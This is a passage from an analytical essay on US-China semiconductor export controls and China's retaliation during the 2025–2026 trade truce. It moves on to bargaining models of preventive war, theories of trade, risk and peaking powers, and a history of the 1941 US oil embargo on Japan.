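After the Busan meeting, China exempted chips for civilian use from its export ban, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order. Wingtech still did not get Nexperia back, because the minister could not reverse an Amsterdam court's separate decision to suspend the chief executive and take away most of Wingtech's control. Nexperia's Dutch head office had also stopped sending wafers to the Chinese factory. China's ban changed the Dutch government's policy within seven weeks but left Nexperia split between its Dutch head office and its Chinese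 factory.

### Retaliation under the truce

The truce did not stop new American restrictions on other goods. After Busan, the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, restricted Chinese testing laboratories, drones, household routers and submarine cables, and later robots and power inverters. On 31 July 2026, a day after senior officials from the two countries held a video call, Washington added more than 40 Chinese organisations to a blacklist over forced labour in Xinjiang.

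China retaliated on 5 August by tightening controls on exports of drone parts to the United States, suspending follow-up factory inspections by American firms for Chinese product certificates, and opening a security investigation into imported printers and copiers. It also blacklisted six American organisations and an American testing company. The commerce ministry called the response restrained overall and threatened more if Washington added restrictions, according to its statement in Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

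The description is fair. Several of the measures closely matched the American ones. China answered limits on its drones with controls on drone parts, and limits on its laboratories with action against American testers. The six organisations had supported American sanctions over Xinjiang, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). The controls on drone parts could hurt American drone makers, which buy many of their parts from China, but China left rare earths out of these measures.

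In 2026, China responded to American chip rules only with statements. *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington moved in May to close a gap involving Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. China's commerce ministry responded in June by urging the United States to correct its practices, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

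The 16 November rule on rented chips threatened Chinese AI companies more directly, and Beijing reacted more sharply. The next day the commerce ministry said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed. The ministry promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", in the wording of Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This condition let Beijing decide later whether the United States had insisted.

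The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng. In his opening remarks, Xi spoke of managing differences. Trump said he would ask China to buy more from American farmers.

Five days later China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony export ban to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The suspension was due to end on 27 November, so China could easily have retaliated by letting it expire and the ban return. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the extension a sign of "continued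 goodwill and flexibility".

By early December, China had announced no countermeasure to the November rule. On 3 December a foreign ministry spokeswoman said only that China's position on American chip controls was consistent, according to the Chinese news report *外交部：中方对于美国对华出口芯片管制的立场是一贯的* (2026). Officials could have slowed rare-earth licences without saying so, and outsiders would learn of that only later, from customs figures or buyers' complaints.

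Beijing had several reasons to wait. The Commerce Department may still soften the rule after public comments close in January. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. China also wants the $30 billion package of mutual tariff cuts agreed in September to take effect. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026), thinks China wants to prolong a "fragile stability" for as long as possible. The rule may also serve one of Beijing's aims, since Chinese companies that cannot rent Nvidia chips abroad have more reason to buy Huawei's.

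### What happens when the truce expires

The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026, but in September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced an extension to 10 January 2027 while the two sides explored a larger deal. He said China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China's October 2025 rare-earth rules also remain suspended until 10 January 2027.

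Even if both sides extend the truce again, American buyers will not return to free trade in minerals, because the April 2025 licences still apply. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China's general licensing rules for gallium and germanium and its ban on sales to the American military also remain in force.

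A dispute over tariffs could end the truce before a dispute over chips does. On 25 November Washington proposed new duties on 14 economies, including 20 per cent on China, saying that they produce more than the market needs. China reserved the right to respond. It also welcomed the exemption for goods covered by the $30 billion package, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026). Both governments still seem to want a deal.

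If the truce lapses, China can immediately restore its rules for foreign-made goods. Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned before the first deadline that this could halt production of goods from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets. The warning is plausible for factories with small stocks, but companies have had a year to build reserves, and many will have done so.

### Tit-for-tat, boldness or preparation?

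Much of China's retaliation looks like tit-for-tat, in which a state answers each move with a similar one and stops when the other side stops. China often responded within days, copied American legal methods and suspended its October 2025 rules when Washington suspended the affiliates rule. But the April 2025 licence requirements applied to buyers everywhere, including in countries that had done nothing to China, and they outlasted the tariffs that provoked them. Tit-for-tat also doesn't explain why China has so far not responded to the November 2026 rule.

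Up to October 2025, China also seemed to be growing bolder. It first filed a legal complaint, then acted against one company, then restricted two metals, and then restricted goods made in other countries. In February 2026 it put Japanese organisations on export-control lists over Japan's military policy, which had little to do with chips. But it has done less against the United States since Busan than before. If China were simply becoming bolder, it would probably have let the gallium ban return in November.

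China had certainly prepared to retaliate. In April 2020, according to CSIS, Xi told a senior economic committee that China must make international production chains more dependent on it, "forming powerful countermeasures and deterrent capabilities". A new export-control law took effect that December. Detailed rules on goods with military uses followed on 1 December 2024, two days before the ban on gallium. If this long preparation explains China's behaviour, a truce is useful because it gives SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT time to expand while China keeps its licensing system. But the explanation fits almost anything China does, since any retaliation can be read as using the tools it prepared and any restraint as saving them.

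The best current explanation is that China spent years preparing the means to retaliate, answers most American measures roughly in kind, and holds back when it would lose more from breaking the truce than from keeping it. This judgement is based on three and a half years of behaviour by a secretive government, and a few events in 2027 could overturn it. The table shows what each simpler explanation predicts.

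| If this happens | Tit-for-tat | Growing boldness | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington lets the truce lapse | China restores the suspended rules and stops there | China adds new minerals or cuts off American allies as well | China restores some rules but protects imports its chipmakers still need |
| Washington withdraws the November rule | China offers a similar concession | China demands more, such as lithography machines | China welcomes the chips but keeps favouring Huawei |
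| Washington tightens controls on chipmaking machines | China imposes a control of similar weight | China answers with a much larger one | China responds mildly until its own machines improve |

The best evidence of whether Beijing is buying time or playing tit-for-tat would be whether its response changes as China's chip industry grows. If it is buying time, it should tolerate American restrictions while its chipmakers still need foreign memory and machines, and retaliate more harshly against similar restrictions once they do not. If it is playing tit-for-tat, it should respond to similar restrictions in much the same way in 2029 as in 2026.

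## Why would a weakening state choose war?

A weakening state may choose war if it expects to lose a lot of power soon, its rival cannot credibly promise to treat it well afterwards, and fighting would do it less harm than the decline. Expecting to be cut off from trade can strengthen this motive, as can having a leader who would lose office by compromising. Theories of such wars explain when they become possible but not how likely they are, and political scientists' findings on stalling and declining powers conflict. Pressure can also prevent war, because a state that slows a rising rival may no longer have a reason to attack it.

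### Why a better deal can fail

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some division of the disputed prize that both would prefer to fighting. States may fail to agree on one because each side hides its strength or bluffs about how hard it would fight. But Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that bluffing and secrecy cannot explain every war. Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted and deciding that this was unacceptable.

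Powell builds on work by the political scientist James Fearon, who showed that a deal can also fail because one side could not be trusted to keep it. A sender that is gaining strength might promise to treat the target generously in future. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states know this promise would be worthless once the stronger one dominates. The target can therefore have a reason to fight even if it does not fear invasion, because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime once it is weak.

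Suppose two states dispute a prize that is worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefit at 0.9 of this year's. The prize is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The target would win a war today with probability 0.5, and the winner would keep the prize for good. War would cost the target 0.5 once. The sender makes all the offers, so it never gives the target more than it needs to in order to avoid war. For the target, fighting now is worth

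0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5

Let *p'* be the target's chance of winning from next year onwards. Next year the sender will offer only as much as war would then be worth to the target, which is 10*p'* − 0.5. This year it can hand over the whole prize, but no more. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × (10*p'* − 0.5)

This is less than 4.5 if *p'* is below about 0.44. If the target expects its chance of winning to fall to 30 per cent, waiting is worth at most 3.25, so it attacks. The sender would promise the target more in later years to avoid the war, but it would have no reason to keep the promise when those years came.

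A slower decline makes a deal possible. The table shows what the sender must offer if the target's chance falls to the same 30 per cent in four equal steps.

| Year | Target's chance of winning | Share of the prize the sender must offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 35% | 0.75 |
| 5 onwards | 30% | 0.25 |

If the target's chance of winning a war stayed at 50 per cent, a share of 0.45 would be enough to prevent one. While the target is declining, the sender must concede about twice that share to make up for the poor terms the sender will offer later. A sender that tightens its controls and concedes nothing else is not making such an offer.

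Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, follows power over many periods and finds that even relatively slow shifts can cause war if they persist, sometimes only after a delay. The size of the decline that rules out a deal also depends on how much the target values the future. If it valued next year's benefit at 0.95 of this year's, a drop of about three percentage points in one year would be enough, compared with six in the example.

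A high enough cost of war rules it out. Fighting now is worth 5 minus the cost, so if the cost is above 4, the target gets more from a single year of the whole prize than from war, and it will wait even if it expects to lose everything later. Below that level, the cost makes little difference. Raising it from 0.5 to 3.5 only lowers the danger point from 44 to 41 per cent, because a later war would be costly too, which lets the sender offer less next year.

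In Powell's own version, war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. If both sides care a great deal about the future, war follows when the target's chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, the threshold is about 11 percentage points. If war would destroy a third, the threshold is 50 points, so a target with even odds today would not attack however far it expected its chances to fall.

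Chips complicate the bargaining because a target that gives up part of its chip industry will be weaker in the next dispute. Powell explains that a series of small concessions of this kind need not lead to war, because each changes the balance of power only slightly. The danger is a single concession that shifts the balance sharply, as handing over a mountain pass might. Agreeing to buy fewer lithography machines each year would be a small concession, while closing the most advanced factories might be a large one.

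A state may also attack because keeping the peace costs too much. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the United States might have to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely, and that the expense could drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Powell uses the letter to illustrate how a state that must arm heavily every year to deter an attack may prefer one war that removes the threat, even if the balance of power is not shifting. China's chip subsidies are far too small to create this motive by themselves, since even the 1 trillion yuan package it considered in 2022 was less than 1 per cent of a year's national output.

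### What a state expects from trade

Trade normally makes war more expensive, since a state that fights its trading partners loses suppliers and customers. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) builds this cost into a model of trade, diplomacy and war to estimate how sanctions change the risk of conflict. But losing trade can also badly hurt a state that depends on it. In *When Trade Leads to War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland (2022) argues that the effect on peace depends on whether the state expects trade to continue. He says dependent states are cautious while they expect to keep their access to goods and markets. If they expect to lose it, they foresee economic and then military decline, and may use force to stop this from happening.

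A hypothetical example shows why dependence on trade can make war either less or more likely. Suppose continued trade is worth 3 to a dependent state, and a cut-off is worth −5 because the state has built its industries around imports. If *q* is the probability that trade continues, the expected value of peace is 3*q* − 5(1 − *q*). Suppose also that war is worth −3.

| Chance that trade continues | Value of peace to a dependent state | Value of peace to a state that trades little (gain of 1, loss of 1.5) |
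|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.75 |
| 50% | −1 | −0.25 |
| 10% | −4.2 | −1.25 |

At 90 per cent, the dependent state has more to lose from war than the state that trades little. Below 25 per cent, the dependent state prefers war, while the other state never does.

Copeland's best-known case is Japan, which had built its economy on imported raw materials and attacked in 1941 after losing its American oil. He also applies the theory to Russia. Ukraine discovered huge gas deposits in its east in 2010 and signed an agreement with Shell in 2013 to develop them. If the project had succeeded, Ukraine would have stopped needing Russian gas and started competing with Russia to supply Europe. Copeland thinks this prospect contributed to Vladimir Putin's sense in 2022 that it was now or never, although he accepts that most accounts put Putin's security fears and imperial ambitions first.

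In Bloomberg's interview *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025), Copeland said that at least 75 per cent of big conflicts between great powers over the last 250 years were directly related to trade. He named Britain's trade restrictions on its American colonies between 1750 and 1776 as the closest parallel to American policy towards China. To estimate the danger of a new embargo, one would also need to know how often states expected to lose their trade and stayed at peace, which the 75 per cent figure does not measure.

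China since 2022 has so far been one such case. It lost legal access to the best chips and had good reason to expect further restrictions, but it has not gone to war. Copeland can reply that China kept most of its other trade, and he said in the interview that he thought China was very unlikely to attack Taiwan because it would lose so much by doing so. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody has said how much trade a state must expect to lose before it becomes dangerous.

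The theory also suggests that narrow controls are safer than broad ones, because China has trade to lose while it still sells goods to America and Europe. A country that cut off all trade with China would have none left to threaten. The theory applies only if the target could get what it needs by force, which is easier to imagine with an oil field than with a chip factory that depends on foreign machines and engineers.

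### Leaders who gamble

The bargaining example assumes that governments weigh gains and losses evenly, but people often do not. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that 80 per cent of the people they asked preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average. Their prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point, usually what they have or think they should have, and take risks to avoid falling below it.

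The theory predicts that a government denied chips will take more risks while it still regards its old access as normal. A compromise that restores half of that access feels like a loss at first, but like a gain once the government has got used to the restrictions. New controls should therefore be more dangerous than old ones of the same severity. A commentary from Tufts University suggests that China might similarly take more risks to preserve its status if it thought its power had peaked.

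This is plausible but hard to test. Outsiders cannot observe a government's reference point, so they can easily choose one afterwards that fits whatever the government did. Kahneman and Tversky also studied individuals making hypothetical choices about money, while ministers and generals argue over a decision for weeks with lives at stake. A taste for risk does not fully explain war either. Powell points out that two governments that both liked gambling could avoid the destruction of war by drawing lots for the prize at the same odds. They fight partly because neither trusts the other to hand over the prize if it loses the draw.

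A leader may also rationally gamble on war if it offers the best chance of staying in office. Powell models this with two factions competing to rule one country. Suppose that country has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. War is then worth 0.4 of the prize to each country, so both would prefer any deal that gives the leader's country between 0.4 and 0.6 of it.

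The leader's faction, however, takes 90 per cent of whatever the country has while in office and 10 per cent once out of it. It has a 30 per cent chance of staying in office after a compromise and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. A defeat leaves both factions with nothing. War is worth 0.328 to the leader, and a deal that gives the country a share *x* is worth 0.34*x*. The leader would need 96 per cent of the prize to accept peace, but the other country will give up at most 60 per cent. The two countries could reach a deal if the leader had at least a 56 per cent chance of staying in office after a compromise.

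The evidence that insecure leaders start wars is mixed. Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, notes that two decades of statistical studies had produced contradictory results about whether unrest at home leads to conflict abroad. Zhang offers one explanation, based on military disputes, mainly in the Western Hemisphere, between 1962 and 2001. Countries with moderate unrest were the most likely to start them, and discontent among the elite mattered while mass unrest did not. If that is right, studies that assume a linear relationship between unrest and conflict would miss the pattern.

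China's record mostly points towards compromise. *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (Fravel, 2005) found that China had settled 17 of its 23 territorial disputes, often with substantial concessions, and argued that leaders are more willing to compromise abroad when they feel threatened at home. *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War* (Fravel, 2023) adds that Chinese leaders have rarely, if ever, started a conflict purely to distract from domestic problems, partly because they control public opinion and protest more tightly than most governments.

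Brookings' *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy* disagrees, arguing that Xi Jinping can use a foreign crisis to win public support and so protect himself from dissatisfied members of the elite. On the question of war, Fravel's evidence is stronger, since a leader can get much of what he needs from a crisis through a naval exercise or a trade boycott. But a leader can give up part of a remote border much more easily than a claim to Taiwan, so the settlements offer limited reassurance. Fravel also thinks a weak economy would make China's leaders more sensitive to foreign challenges. In a passage quoted in MIT Political Science's *Taylor Fravel quotation from piece in Foreign Affairs*, he warns that more pressure could backfire by making Beijing want to prove its resolve.

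### Do powers fight when they stop rising?

The American foreign policy scholars Hal Brands and Michael Beckley think the most dangerous states are those that have risen quickly and then begin to stall. A state that is still rising can wait, and one that has declined for a long time may be too weak to fight. *China Is a Declining Power* (Brands and Beckley, 2021) argues that a state between these two stages has both the strength to act and a reason to hurry.

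*The Peril of Peaking Powers* (Beckley, 2023) uses 150 years of economic slowdowns to explain why a weakening state would choose war. An earlier Beckley paper, *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, selected great powers that had grown by at least 3.5 per cent a year for a decade and then less than half as fast over the next. It found nearly a dozen and concluded that none of them quietly accepted slower growth.

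| Power | What it did after growth slowed |
|---|---|
| United States, late nineteenth century | Raised tariffs, built a large navy, fought Spain and took territory overseas |
| Russia, around 1900 | Sent about 170,000 soldiers to Manchuria and parts of Korea, then lost a war to Japan |
| Germany and Japan, between the world wars | Turned to dictatorship and conquest |
| France, from the 1970s | Stationed 14,000 soldiers in former African colonies and intervened about a dozen times |
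| Japan, from the 1970s | Invested heavily abroad and enlarged its armed forces, without a war |
| Russia, after 2008 | Pressed its neighbours to join a trade bloc and annexed Crimea |

Beckley counts both Japan's purchases of foreign companies in the 1970s and its conquests in the 1930s as expansion. Almost any large economy would meet such a broad definition, including many that were still growing fast, so the table alone does not show that slowdowns make states more aggressive. Showing that would require comparing these powers with similar ones whose growth did not slow.

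In *The Dangers of Peak China*, Beckley (2023) gives a more useful account of why some of them became violent. The two conditions he names are closed foreign markets and an autocratic government with close ties to industry. A state that can still sell abroad may recover through trade, as Japan tried to do in the 1970s. An autocrat can protect favoured companies and make ordinary people pay for expansion. Imperial Russia, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and today's Russia met both conditions, and all five used military coercion or conquest. But Beckley drew the rule from the same small group of cases, so they are not an independent test of it.

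Brands and Beckley's other main example is Germany in 1914, where the threat was military as much as economic. Russia was adding 470,000 men to its army and learning to mobilise faster, France was enlarging its army, and Britain planned to build two battleships for every German one. German commanders expected to be hopelessly outmatched by 1916 or 1917. The case fits the bargaining example well, because Russia could not have convinced Germany and Austria that it would make no new demands in the Balkans once it was stronger. But Germany's leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so miscalculation probably mattered too.

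Responsible Statecraft's *What if China is not rising, making it more dangerous?* (2022) objects that Brands and Beckley treated one of many explanations of 1914 and 1941 as established history. Several of the others have little to do with fear of decline.

A different set of cases gives nearly the opposite result. In *Twilight of the Titans*, Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied 16 cases since 1870 in which a strong state lost ground to others. Most of the declining states cut their armed forces and avoided conflict, and only those that did so recovered their position, according to a Defense One review, *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018). The reviewer doubts that the pattern is general. Britain is the declining power in six of the 16 cases and Germany the rising one in eight, so the book may partly describe British caution and German ambition. She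 also thinks a state will fight harder to keep first place than to avoid slipping from third to fifth.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they picked different kinds of states. MacDonald and Parent picked states that had fallen behind their rivals, while Beckley picked states whose own growth had slowed sharply after a boom, whether or not a rival had overtaken them. States may become pushier when a boom ends and more cautious once they have clearly lost ground, but neither sample is large enough to show this.

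China's official growth rate fell by more than half between 2007 and 2019, and its autocratic government owns or supports many of its largest companies. China therefore meets most of Beckley's conditions, although it still exports enormous amounts. In an interview with Tufts Now (2026), Beckley said he still considered China a massive threat but questioned how strong it would be in a major crisis. He also cited studies suggesting that older, more indebted societies are less willing to support military adventures, and pointed to Japan and Germany today.

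China's growth had already halved before the 2022 chip controls, so the controls did not cause its slowdown, though they could add to it. They may matter more as a sign that foreign markets are closing. Beckley supports targeted chip controls but warns that a full technological embargo could provoke a violent response.

### When sanctions make war less likely

So far this section has assumed that the target is the declining state. Many American supporters of chip controls fear the reverse, that China will overtake the United States. In that case the sender has the motive for preventive war, and sanctions offer it a way to stop the target's rise without fighting. McCormack and Pascoe (2017) use a formal model in *Sanctions and Preventive War* to show that sanctions can make a shift in power more gradual when it would otherwise lead the sender to attack.

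Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* describes a model in which sanctions reduce consumption in both countries and shift military power towards the sender. Weak sanctions do not slow the target enough to matter. Moderate ones make war much less likely, but very severe ones may lead the target to arm quickly or attack before the sanctions take effect.

The bargaining example produces the same pattern if the target starts out rising. Suppose war would also cost the sender 0.5, so that fighting now is worth 4.5 to each side. The sender makes the offers, so next year it will keep everything except what it must give the target to prevent war. For the sender, waiting is worth at most

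1 + 0.9 × (10.5 − 10*p'*)

This is below 4.5 if the target's chance of winning will be above about 66 per cent. As before, the target attacks if its chance will be below 44 per cent. Peace is possible if its chance will be between 44 and about 66 per cent.

| Sanctions | Target's chance of winning next year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | The sender attacks |
| Moderate | 60% | Peace |
| Severe | 35% | The target attacks |

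The warning about cornered adversaries and the case for containment therefore follow from the same assumptions, and both imply that a large, fast shift in power is dangerous, whichever side it favours. They differ on what would happen without the sanctions and how much the sanctions change it. The exact limits of the peaceful range depend on who makes the offers. If the target made them, the range would run from 34 to 56 per cent, and the moderate sanctions in the table would be too weak.

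McCormack and Pascoe also argue that sanctions may have worked even if the sender's position worsens after it imposes them, because that position might have worsened faster without them. This logic is sound, but it makes the policy hard to prove wrong. Supporters of the chip controls can say that China would be further ahead without them, and critics can say that it would be less hostile.

One case is Iran, which had bought most of its weapons from the West before its 1979 revolution and then lost access to parts during its war with Iraq. Peace Science Digest reports that only 12 of Iran's original 500 helicopters still worked by the end of the war, and that Iran had received 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered beforehand. The sanctions clearly weakened Iran's forces, but it is much less clear that they prevented an American attack. Iran was also in a poor position to start another war,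 because it was already fighting Iraq, which had invaded it.

In *Deterrence and Preventive Sanctions*, Di Lonardo and Tyson use a different model to show that sanctions can sometimes make a threat of military intervention deter a target when the threat alone would fail. In other conditions, the threat already deters the target, so sanctions add less. If the state imposing controls could reliably deter an attack by military means, severe controls would be less likely to provoke one, because the target would expect to lose even if it struck early.

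The timing of the loss matters as well as its size. A target attacks early only if it can see a decline coming while it is still strong. If sanctions took full effect at once, it would already have lost its best chance to fight. Denying commodity chips to an army at war comes closer to having this immediate effect than denying AI accelerators does. Denying accelerators gives the target years of warning, but it also spreads the loss over those years, which leaves more room for a deal in each of them. There would be less room if both governments came to believe that a short lead in AI could decide a war.

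Neither side can measure any of these probabilities. The peaceful range in the example is only 22 percentage points wide, and Washington and Beijing could easily disagree by more than that about each side's chance of winning a war today. A sender that overestimates the target's rise may choose controls that it considers moderate but the target considers severe.

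## Did the oil embargo drive Japan to war in 1941?

The oil embargo probably decided when Japan went to war with the United States, and it helped persuade hesitant leaders that waiting was worse than fighting. The aims that made a settlement so hard to reach predated the embargo. Japan had been fighting in China for four years, refused to leave, and chose to move into southern Indochina before the oil stopped. AI chips are less like oil than the popular comparison suggests, mainly because Japan used up its oil by burning it and could capture more by force.

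### From the war in China to the freeze

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. In ChinaTalk's interview *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, the historian Michael Barnhart traces the thinking behind this to the First World War. He says Japanese army officers admired the German army and decided that Germany had lost because the British navy cut off its imports. Japan was even more exposed, since it imported 90 per cent of its oil, mostly from the United States, which the Japanese navy regarded as its main enemy. The army's solution was to conquer the resources Japan lacked, but the war in China instead used up Japan's stocks and antagonised the Americans.

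President Roosevelt's administration restricted trade with Japan step by step. Record's *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009) and Bloomberg Opinion's *Japan's Path to World War II Shows Risks of Trump's Huawei Ban* describe the main measures.

| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| June 1938 | Asks aircraft makers not to sell to countries that bomb civilians |
| July 1939 | Gives notice that it will end the 1911 trade treaty with Japan |
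| July 1940 | Bans sales of high-octane aviation petrol, some lubricants and some grades of steel and scrap iron |
| September 1940 | Bans sales of all scrap iron |
| December 1940 and January 1941 | Adds iron ore, steel, copper, zinc, nickel and other metals |
| July 1941 | Freezes Japanese assets |

The scrap ban forced Japan's steel mills to draw down their stocks and run well below capacity. But Roosevelt did not restrict ordinary oil, and Japan could still buy lower-octane fuel that its aircraft could use. In July 1940 the treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, proposed stopping all oil shipments to Japan and having Britain destroy the wells in the Dutch East Indies. Sumner Welles, then acting secretary of state, objected that this could drive Japan into a war with Britain, as 안 recounts in *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (2024).

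Japan tried to buy more oil elsewhere. The United States produced 63 per cent of the world's oil and the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, only 3 per cent, but that 3 per cent was enough to cover Japan's imports. In late 1940 oil companies there agreed to sell a Japanese mission about 1.8 million tons, a little over half of what it wanted. A second round of talks failed on 17 June 1941, according to Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025).

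Five days later Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and Japan's leaders argued over whether to join the attack. On 2 July, at an imperial conference, a formal meeting before the emperor, they decided to go south instead. *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history by Morton, describes how they planned to keep talking to Washington while taking bases in southern Indochina, and accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Japan could attack Malaya, Singapore and the Dutch East Indies from those bases. The French colonial authorities yielded to an ultimatum, and Japanese troops moved in late that month.

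### How the freeze became an embargo

Roosevelt froze Japan's assets on 26 July, putting all trade involving Japanese interests under government control (White House, 1941). He did not intend to cut off oil completely, because he thought that would push Japan into attacking the Indies. He told a cabinet member that the freeze would be a "noose around Japan's neck" and that he would "give it a jerk now and then".

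A Japanese buyer now needed one permission to export the oil and another to pay for it with frozen dollars. The Foreign Funds Control Committee, with members from the State, Treasury and Justice departments, decided on the payments. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state who had wanted tougher sanctions for years, represented the State Department. At first the committee held applications "without action" while it waited for instructions, according to *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*. On 1 August Washington also banned exports of motor fuel and aviation lubricants to "aggressor countries", according to JACAR, a Japanese government archive. Japan already held licences for other oil, but the committee never released the money, as Friar Musings' *Unintended Consequences* (2026) explains.

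Edward Miller's *Bankrupting the Enemy* (U.S. Naval Institute) shows why Japan could not pay another way. Japan had gold, but the US Treasury had been the only open market for it since 1939, and Roosevelt closed that market to Japan. Japan also had a secret reserve of dollars in New York, which American officials discovered. State Department records show officials discussing whether to release any frozen money while Japan still had other funds in the Americas. In August Japan offered to trade $60 million of silk for American goods, mainly oil, without using dollars. Acheson rejected the offer on 15 September, according to Vandenbroeck.

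Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japan's assets. On 31 July, a British minister told Parliament that the government had complete control of payments between Britain and Japan and would keep in close touch with Washington (Hansard, 1941). Together the three governments cut off between half and three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade. After Roosevelt returned from meeting Winston Churchill in August, he found out that the oil had stopped, and he left the embargo in place. Record thinks Roosevelt may have feared that lifting it would look like a retreat or decided that a Japanese attack was coming anyway.

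### How long could Japan wait?

Jeffrey Record estimates that Japan had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less if it fought a major campaign. In late July Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough for a year and a half of war. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's planning board, warned in September that stocks would run out by the following June or July. In October Nagano said the navy was burning 400 tons an hour, or about 290,000 tons a month.

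Suzuki gave the imperial conference of 5 November a more detailed forecast that assumed Japan would go to war and capture the Indies. The table shows his figures, and the year-end stocks calculated from them, in millions of kilolitres.

| Year of war | Stock at start | From the Indies | Home and synthetic oil | Use | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.40 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 5.20 | 4.05 |
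| 2 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 5.00 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 4.50 | 0.80 | 4.75 | 2.20 |

Japan would therefore use about 430,000 kilolitres a month in the first year. On the same figures, its stocks would run out after about 22 months without oil from the Indies, but with that oil they would fall to roughly four months' use and then start to recover. The plan left almost no margin, but unlike waiting, it offered a way out of the shortage.

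Japan's leaders also worried about the American navy. In July 1940 Congress had ordered a 70 per cent increase in naval tonnage, including 18 aircraft carriers. Japan's fleet was 70 per cent as large as the American one in late 1941, and its planners correctly expected the ratio to fall as the new ships arrived, even without any losses.

| Year | Japanese naval tonnage as a share of American |
|---|---|
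| 1941 | 70% |
| 1942 | 65% |
| 1943 | 50% |
| 1944 | 30% |

Few Japanese leaders expected to win a long war. They hoped to seize South-East Asia quickly, fortify a ring of islands, and inflict such heavy losses that the United States would settle. Morton adds that they favoured December because the tides and moon suited landings in the Philippines, and because the army wanted to finish in Malaya by spring in case the Soviet Union attacked Manchuria. They thought American reinforcements would make the plan extremely dangerous by March 1942.

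### The last negotiations

In August the prime minister, Prince Fumimaro Konoye, proposed a personal meeting with Roosevelt. Washington replied that the two governments had to settle their main disputes first. On 6 September an imperial conference agreed to keep negotiating but to be ready for war by the end of October. The main obstacle was that the United States wanted Japan to withdraw its troops from China. On 14 October Konoye urged the war minister, General Hideki Tojo, to "give in for a time" on this point. Tojo refused, Konoye resigned, and Tojo replaced him.

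The conference of 5 November approved two final offers. Under Proposal A, Japan would leave most of China after a peace treaty but keep troops in some areas for about 25 years. Under Proposal B, it would leave southern Indochina at once. In return the United States would supply oil, help Japan get resources from the Indies and stop interfering in Japan's dealings with China.

Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, rejected the first offer and considered a temporary deal in reply to the second. The American army and navy wanted one to gain time to reinforce the Philippines. But China's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, protested strongly, and Churchill supported him. On 26 November Hull instead handed over a statement of the full American position, including a demand that Japan withdraw from China. The Japanese fleet had already left for Hawaii, with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded.

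On 30 November Konoye asked why Japan could not carry on "with broken economic relations but without war". Tojo answered that this would mean "gradual impoverishment". The next day an imperial conference voted unanimously for war, and on 7 December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor.

### Why did Japan choose war?

Record argues that the embargo left Japan with a choice between economic ruin and giving up its empire, so that war looked better than waiting. He quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found a "prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives" rather than a rush to suicide. Copeland starts his account in the 1930s, when Britain, France and the United States raised trade barriers and Japan began to doubt that it could rely on their markets and materials. The September conference papers support both accounts. They contain a prediction that the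 United States would demand more and more once it had rearmed, which is close to a textbook case of the commitment problem.

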